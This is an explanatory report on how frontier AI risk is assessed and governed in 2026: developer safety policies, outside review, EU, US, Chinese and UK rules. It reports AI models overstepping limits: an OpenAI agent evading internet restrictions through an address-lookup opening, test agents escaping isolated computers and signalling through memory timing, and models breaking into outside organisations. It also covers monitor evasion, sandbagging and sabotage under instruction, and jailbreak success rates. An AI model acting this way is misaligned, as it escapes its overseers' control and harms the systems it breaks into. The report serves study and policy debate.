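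Better access also doesn't let the public check the reviewer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. That may be a good safety reason for secrecy, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

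Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data in November and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. The two companies may differ, or one analysis may be wrong. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing Anthropic's data.

Even so, outside review has produced results that Anthropic's own process had not. Anthropic discovered the missed test runs, and with them the fourth break-in, while collecting records for METR. METR's questions also led to changes in at least two risk reports, and METR told the public in its reviews that some of Anthropic's arguments were weaker than the company's ratings suggested. METR did this without a regulator's power, but it needed Anthropic's cooperation, which a developer with more to hide could refuse.

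Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that verifying developers' claims is premature when nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. A reviewer of a safety case has to judge whether the method makes sense, whereas an auditor can check a company's accounts against accepted rules. On this view, developers should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions, so that other researchers can find mistakes and work out what the rules should be.

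## How do assessments change what developers do?

An assessment protects people only if somebody acts on it. Many AI developers have announced *if-then commitments*, which require them to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, the company with the coding agent might commit that if the agent can complete a full day's work unsupervised, a person must approve every command that deletes data.

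An if-then commitment lets a developer delay the expense of a safeguard until the danger is close. The developer also decides how to respond before it has a finished model it wants to sell. But the commitment works only if testers can tell when a model has reached the capability that triggers the safeguard, and if the developer can build the safeguard in time.

### Three companies' policies

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Google's framework of April 2026:

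| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four, for known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical capability levels, with lower alert thresholds |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
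| Required safeguard | A company plan for each threshold, such as keeping its filters against weapons misuse at least as strong as now | At High, enough protection to release the model; at Critical, protection during development too | Enough protection to make the remaining risk acceptable before release |
| Room for exceptions | Not bound by the stricter safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May change an alert threshold if the risk is still acceptable |

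All three companies decide for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders. It reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and assesses the risk that remains, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Senior management can reject its advice, although a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

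At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. The board and the Trust must approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

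Version 3 replaced that promise with two lists, one of Anthropic's own plans and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ most on AI that can automate research. Anthropic plans to keep central records of its AI development, search them for suspicious behaviour, and start ambitious research on computer security. Its recommendation to the industry is much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither its own staff, including the CEO, nor even users backed by the most powerful states could use its model to cause a catastrophe.

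When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) described problems with both halves of the if-then commitment. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models came close to them without clearly crossing them. Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of security for model files was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher ASLs to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

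Its main argument is that one company cannot control the total risk. Suppose five developers each add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If the most careful one stops developing AI, the total falls to 4 points. But if its customers and researchers move to a careless rival, raising that rival's share from 1 point to 2.5, the total becomes 5.5.

The conclusion depends on that last number. If the rival's share rose only to 1.5 points, the total would be 4.5, and stopping would still have helped. Nobody can measure the increase in advance, and any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument to keep going.

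The rewrite also lacks a commitment to delay where one would matter most, when close competitors may have weak safeguards. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards and its own are not yet as good. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards or Anthropic can't tell. If four competitors each independently have an 80 per cent chance of having convincing evidence of safety, the chance that all four have it is 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

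After readers raised questions, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, so the addition does not restore the old commitment. The new policy is more open, however, because it requires Anthropic to discuss in its risk reports whether it meets the standards it recommends to others. This lets outsiders see where it falls short.

### Rules that change along the way

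Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and some revisions relaxed rules that it had struggled to follow. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and could not show that its tests in one area left the required sixfold safety margin. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

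Anthropic reported these lapses itself and gave sensible reasons for the changes: rushing made the tests worse, and nobody could measure the margin reliably. But if a company can rewrite a rule after failing to meet it, it is under less pressure to meet the next one.

The threshold for automated research has been especially hard to define. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. If a developer's models normally improve ninefold in a year, from more computation and better methods, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold. Under Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if other sources of progress fell by half and AI tools made up the difference, progress would be twice as fast as without AI but would not count as doubled.

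Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady rate does not indicate. The new wording took effect a week before the date covered by the August risk report, in which Anthropic concluded it had not crossed the threshold. METR later questioned that conclusion, and in a case this close, the exact wording can decide whether a commitment applies.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

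Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not shown that the model would. It added filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and strengthened its security against theft of the model.

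Anthropic made the decision because of a planned threshold, though the evidence was unclear and it had to use its judgement. The commitment worked as intended, since Anthropic added protection when it was in doubt. It has kept improving the filters since then, and some other companies have introduced similar ones.

The evidence was still not much clearer by February 2026. Anthropic's models then passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But neither these tests nor the large laboratory trial of 2025, which Anthropic had supported, could show that the risk was high. Anthropic found that this uncertainty was a good enough reason to protect its own models but too weak to persuade other companies and governments to act.

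Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet shortly before applying it. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security requirements. It argued that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the public model than by stealing a copy. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic changed the requirements for that reason or to meet the deadline.

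Anthropic describes the cost of the safeguards as reasonable, so this case does not show how the company would act if a commitment required it to give up a major product.

### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI's Astra model was a more expensive test of whether assessments change what developers do. Under the company's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

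On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level. The evidence grew stronger over the next few weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a newer test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

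By then OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It estimated that its monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

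An incident and a planned threshold both prompted these steps, and their effects can be partly separated. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, while the extra monitoring of Astra followed the finding of 7 August. Astra played no part in the break-in, so the threshold probably did change how OpenAI handled Astra.

The incident also exposed a flaw in the framework, because real harm first occurred below the level of danger at which OpenAI had committed to protect development. That requirement applied only to models rated Critical. OpenAI had given none of its earlier models that rating, so the requirement had not applied to the models that broke into Hugging Face.

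OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after confirming the Critical rating, having decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would still have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added other layers, including software that looks for misuse, and initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted these limits would also block some legitimate work by people defending their systems.

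OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But monitoring, one of OpenAI's main safeguards, had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on tests without being caught and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI had found no sign that Astra did this on its own, but it was releasing its most dangerous model so far with weaker monitoring.

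### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the Astra release, an OpenAI agent in training got round its internet restrictions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent had to identify a person from clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the company's software blocked the request. It then found an opening in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent the chatbot questions through it. After a test question about the capital of France, it sent 18 more, including four about how to get further access to the internet.

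A monitor raised an alert, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

OpenAI abandoned that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. An incident prompted the pause, but an assessment helped to show why the incident mattered. OpenAI's safety case was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, and the agent had just done so. Because the assumption was written down, OpenAI had something definite to check, although it seems to have decided on the wider pause only after the incident.

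During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It called full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, a goal not yet reached.

OpenAI also used AI agents to attack its own training systems, which revealed many more problems than the incident itself had. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some escaped from the isolated computers meant to contain them. Others found they could communicate by changing how quickly data loaded from a processor's memory, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

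Training restarted on 1 October without live internet access. OpenAI plans to restore access once its safeguards are good enough, but has not explained how it will judge them. By November it had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This would save little time in a repeat of September's delay, because people took hours to decide to give the order. OpenAI made a more relevant change by requiring a safety review before its staff can use a new model and another before its release. It also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

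### SaferAI's scores

In 2025 SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

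SaferAI found that nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept, a named level of capability at which it would pause development, and a systematic search for unknown risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does list conditions for halting development among the common features, but a general promise to stop if safeguards are not ready is much vaguer than a named capability that would trigger a pause.

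The scores are a useful test of what companies have promised, but not of whether they keep those promises. A company could publish an excellent framework and ignore it. A company can also act without being required to. OpenAI's September pause was a significant step, though no capability threshold required it. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's new review process.

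### Do assessments constrain developers?

Assessments have changed how developers protect and release their models, and have sometimes delayed the models by weeks. The best evidence is that OpenAI stopped its Astra work in August, because the delay was costly and was based on a threshold the company had set years earlier. The release is weaker evidence that assessments constrain developers, since OpenAI had defined the threshold, run the tests and judged its own safeguards.

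Crossing a threshold has also become less of an obstacle to release as developers have gained experience. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was again rated Critical for cybersecurity and was its first public model rated High for AI self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI added monitoring and further checks, but Mowshowitz doubts they would be enough in a serious case.

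Incidents have had a broader effect than thresholds. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to change its monitoring, isolate its research systems and start rewriting a framework that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued at the time that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, although it had recently disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Neither company stopped developing more capable models.

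Some delays have no public link to a threshold or an incident. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether an assessment influenced such a decision.

Competition makes delays harder. OpenAI complained that its pause had put it at a disadvantage when it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It proposed shared capability limits that no company could exceed without first showing that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would depend partly on how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged is hard to compare between companies.

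ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has since agreed to give METR and three other organisations access to its internal models, training data and monitoring systems, which could help outsiders judge how it makes decisions about safety.

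The hardest test of an if-then commitment would come if a developer had nearly finished a model whose safeguards needed another year of work, while a less careful rival was about to release its own model. No developer has yet faced this situation in public. Anthropic's current policy would not require it to wait, and OpenAI's framework would let the company adjust its requirements once the rival had released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

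## How do governments use AI risk assessments?

A developer that fears losing customers to a careless rival has a reason to continue despite the risks. A government can impose rules on both companies, but it first has to work out which models are dangerous. Governments use risk assessments in four ways: they sort AI systems into legal classes, require developers to assess their own models, test models directly, and decide when to intervene, for example by blocking a release.

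*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, compared 24 countries' arrangements for frontier AI safety and governance as of August 2026. Most countries had set up institutions but were weaker at testing models and checking whether developers followed the rules. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

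### The European Union's risk classes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Lawmakers changed many of its dates in 2026, and these are the current ones:

| Class | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | Nobody may sell or use the system | February 2025 |
| High-risk use | Hiring, education, policing, border control, critical infrastructure | Risk management, records and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
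| High-risk part of a regulated product | Safety components in machinery or medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, AI-generated images | People must know that they are dealing with AI | August 2026, with watermarking by 2 December |
| Everything else | Spam filters | No specific duties | – |

The company's coding agent would normally fall into the last class, even though it could wipe the order database. Using the same model to rank job applicants would be high-risk. The class therefore depends on how much is at stake in a use, not how often the system fails. This makes the law predictable, because a business can look up its duties without estimating a probability. But an agent that can break into other companies' systems is dangerous regardless of its intended use.

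The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Amendments now in force delayed these duties by 16 months, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament says lawmakers wanted the necessary technical standards to be ready first. Lawmakers also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material.

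National Law Review reports that the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. These rules apply regardless of how a model is used. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act does not explain in detail how to assess systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) therefore published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which includes a safety and security chapter drafted by independent experts. Signing the Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets its legal duties under the Act.

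For a developer that has signed, an assessment has six main steps:

1. Write a framework that explains how the company will assess risks and which risks it will accept.
2. Identify the risks. Every developer must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, then look for others and write scenarios for them.
3. Analyse each risk by gathering general information, testing the model, modelling how harm could occur, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release.
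4. Compare the results with tiers of risk set in advance, leaving a safety margin in case the tests understated the danger.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and assess it again, or restrict, delay or withdraw the model.
6. Send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release, and update it when the risk changes.

Suppose the company's agent runs on a new model whose developer has defined a cyberattack tier as "can break into a well-protected network without help". In tests, the model completes eight of the ten stages of such an attack. Under a strict reading, the model has not reached the tier, but it may still fall within the safety margin. The developer would then have to treat the tier as reached, or explain to the AI Office why not.

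These steps follow the order of the ISO 31000 process, and a regulator reads the result. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code. Any company may copy this framework.

The Code leaves the most important decision to developers, who choose their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. But they will often have to use methods that are at least "state of the art", unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. A company therefore could not rely for years on a benchmark that every new model passes.

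Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights or property.

HaystackID reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, order changes and impose fines. Fines for general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model, test it and have it taken off the market. The EU therefore has legal powers for all four uses, though its powers over general-purpose models are only a few months old.

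### Three American states

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so states have written their own. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily override some of them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

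California's definition covers only harm from a "single incident", so it excludes losses that add up over many smaller ones. If criminals used a model for 1,000 frauds that cost $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would legally count as catastrophic. The MIT survey of 272 experts counted such losses together, which is one reason its probabilities were so high. California's definition is closer to what most people mean by a catastrophe, but it leaves slow, widespread harm to other laws.

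Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation and does not require an outside audit.

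New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it uses much the same definition of catastrophic risk. Its reporting deadline is stricter, at 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also does not require an outside audit.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The main difference is that it is the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

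A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion under the EU's 3 per cent rule, but only $1 million for a first violation in California or New York. The state laws therefore rely more on publicity. Once a developer has published a framework, journalists, investors and courts can compare it with what the company did.

Reporting deadlines also help only if the law covers the right events. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would qualify only on other grounds, for example if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Yet such events give the most useful warning, because they happen before anyone has died.

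### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. A company's own controls monitor its models, an internal team tests those controls, an outside auditor examines them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results.

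The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor, and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have held a board committee meeting.

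The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they would check. They have no deadline for finishing, and each company writes its own standards. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without assessing whether those rules keep the risk low. That would still be useful. In July, OpenAI had monitoring software that it wasn't using in the tests that went wrong, and an auditor could have found that out by asking.

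The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and praised the companies for policing themselves. The new task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI risks. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that it may consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would fill the largest gap in the accord, which relies on companies to disclose their own failures voluntarily.

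### China's grading

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025, grades risk by where people use a system, how capable it is, and how many people it reaches. A coding agent in one small shop would rank low on setting and reach, while the same model running payments for a large bank would rank high on all three. The EU's risk classes depend mostly on where a system is used. Adding capability and reach makes sense, because a fault that harms one user in a million matters more when a system has a billion users. But the framework is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law by grading its system too low.

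Under the binding rules, a company must complete a security assessment and register any service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public. A national standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, most of them about the content of answers and training data, and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and it must refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

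The last figure is unusual because it limits false alarms as well as missed ones. Without it, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused almost everything. The test reveals much less about whether an agent might escape its developer's control, because reading single answers cannot measure that.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute rather than a regulator, has a more developed system of yellow and red lines for frontier models.

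Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest different responses for different kinds of risk. Their report drew on contributors from many Chinese companies and universities but does not represent any government. Frequent, fast-spreading harm such as fraud calls for quick containment. Harm that builds slowly, such as harm to employment, calls for long-term monitoring and early adjustment. If harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance, and keep the means to shut a system down. Routine oversight is enough for other risks. This would help a regulator with limited staff decide which risks need immediate action and which need monitoring over several years, which a single severity score does not show.

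### Testing without the power to compel

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models for their governments. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and it can test in classified settings.

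Developers take part in US government testing voluntarily. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated similar agreements, which brought in every major American developer, but that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a period for government review of models before release and classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), that framework is also voluntary.

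CAISI's weak position soon became visible. In June, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It continued to test models for the government. By November, it had a new name that included "Super Intelligence", no permanent leader, and a budget of $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

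Some people thought this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared political pressure on its findings. Secrecy makes the critics' fear harder to check. The government has good reasons not to publish details of how a model could attack a power station, but if it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether a model did well, did badly and went on sale anyway, or was never tested.

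The British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and publishes much more, including its own mistakes, but it has no more power over developers. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that a committee of MPs and peers concluded in September 2026 that British regulators could not test AI systems before release or block any that posed an unacceptable risk. When the institute found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, it could tell the developers but could not require them to fix anything.

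One advantage of voluntary testing is that companies may share more with a partner than with an inspector who could block their product. But it is weakest when testing matters most, because a developer has the strongest reason to delay access or skip the test when it suspects its model will fail and a rival is about to release one.

### What the British committee recommended

In November, another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, went further and listed ten gaps in the UK's protection against AI risk in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Three of these gaps determine whether an assessment can have any effect: nobody has defined which risks are acceptable, the government has no legal right of access to models, and it cannot stop a model's release.

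A House of Commons select committee heard developers promise not to release unsafe models, but found that they used different thresholds for acceptable risk and judged for themselves whether they had met them. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes how the committee would prefer to divide the work. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

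Separating these jobs has practical benefits. If the institute also set the limits, it might hesitate to report a result that would force a decision with serious drawbacks. And scientists can estimate that a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide whether the benefits are worth that risk.

The committee found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or hear about incidents. It also doesn't settle what happens if the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Developers of high-risk systems should therefore have to prove their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access.

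The *power to stop* would let the new regulator pause dangerous training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks its developer cannot control. It includes training and testing because the incidents of the summer all happened before or outside an ordinary release, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them.

The government need not accept these recommendations. The committee also acknowledges that their reach is limited because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a chatbot off the British market, but could not stop a company from training a model in California or publishing it for anyone to download. The committee therefore also wants an international convention, but says that work on it must not delay safeguards in Britain.

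The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since made AI the main subject of Britain's year leading the G20. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on 30 November he told MPs the institute believed, though it was not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. He called for human control of AI, openness from developers, and oversight by independent experts. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that the institute will propose international technical standards.

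### A weekly council on AI risk

Burnham was asking governments to act on a warning that the institute itself called highly uncertain. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes making such decisions routine through a federal AI risks council that would meet every week.

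Technical leaders from the main AI developers would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review recent incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signals was, and what the government should do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, what remained unknown, and ways to reduce the risk.

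The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks earlier efforts lacked such an official. Her former agency brought competing companies together to share information about cyber threats, but no single person had to act on the result. The proposal would address failures like OpenAI's in May, when a warning did not get beyond one team.

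Easterly supports the idea with disasters that followed ignored warnings: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. These cases show that institutions can miss good warnings, but they don't show how often such warnings are right. Finding that out would also require counting the memos and engineers' complaints that were not followed by a disaster. Easterly accepts that not every warning justifies drastic action.

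A council that looks for the most dangerous plausible story each week will find one each week. Suppose it reviews ten signals a week, or 520 a year, and five of those 520 are signs of a real coming disaster. If it recognises four of the five and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it will raise about 30 alarms a year, and about 26 of them will be false. If an official treated all of them as emergencies, the president would soon stop listening.

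The government could set up the plan quickly because it would need no new law. The official could tell government agencies to run more tests, but without a law a developer could refuse to hand over its model. Companies might also describe their incidents less frankly with competitors in the room. Clayton's task force already brings the companies and security officials together, so the government could add a weekly assessment to the task force's work.

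### How early should a government act?

How strong the evidence has to be depends on what the government wants to do with it. A measure is worth its cost if the chance of harm is above

p* = C / (H × r)

where C is the cost of the measure, H is the harm and r is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent. Take a possible harm of $10 billion. If extra testing costs $2 million and would prevent half of the harm on average, it is worth doing at any probability above 0.04 per cent, or 1 in 2,500. If a three-month halt costs $500 million and would prevent 80 per cent, the probability has to be above about 6 per cent. A signal that suggests a 1 per cent chance of disaster therefore justifies the tests but not the halt.

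This supports Easterly's case for acting early, as long as most early actions impose little burden. It also partly answers the objection from White House advisers such as David Sacks, who warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. A test that runs alongside a developer's own need not delay a release. But a government that called a halt after every worrying result would cause the delays they fear and give developers a reason to stop sharing results.

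A halt loses revenue. It also delays security teams that use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software, which can leave them exposed to attackers with other tools. However, the formula values a disaster only at its average cost, and a society may reasonably pay more than that to avoid one it could not recover from.

A developer can switch off a model on its own website if evidence of danger appears later, but it cannot recall an open-weight model after release. A government could therefore sensibly ask for stronger proof of safety before a release that cannot be undone. The British committee lists the lack of such safeguards among its ten gaps.

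Acting early also means writing rules before anyone knows what the technology will become. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. The law was also ready before the standards that companies needed to comply with it, which led to the delay to the high-risk duties.

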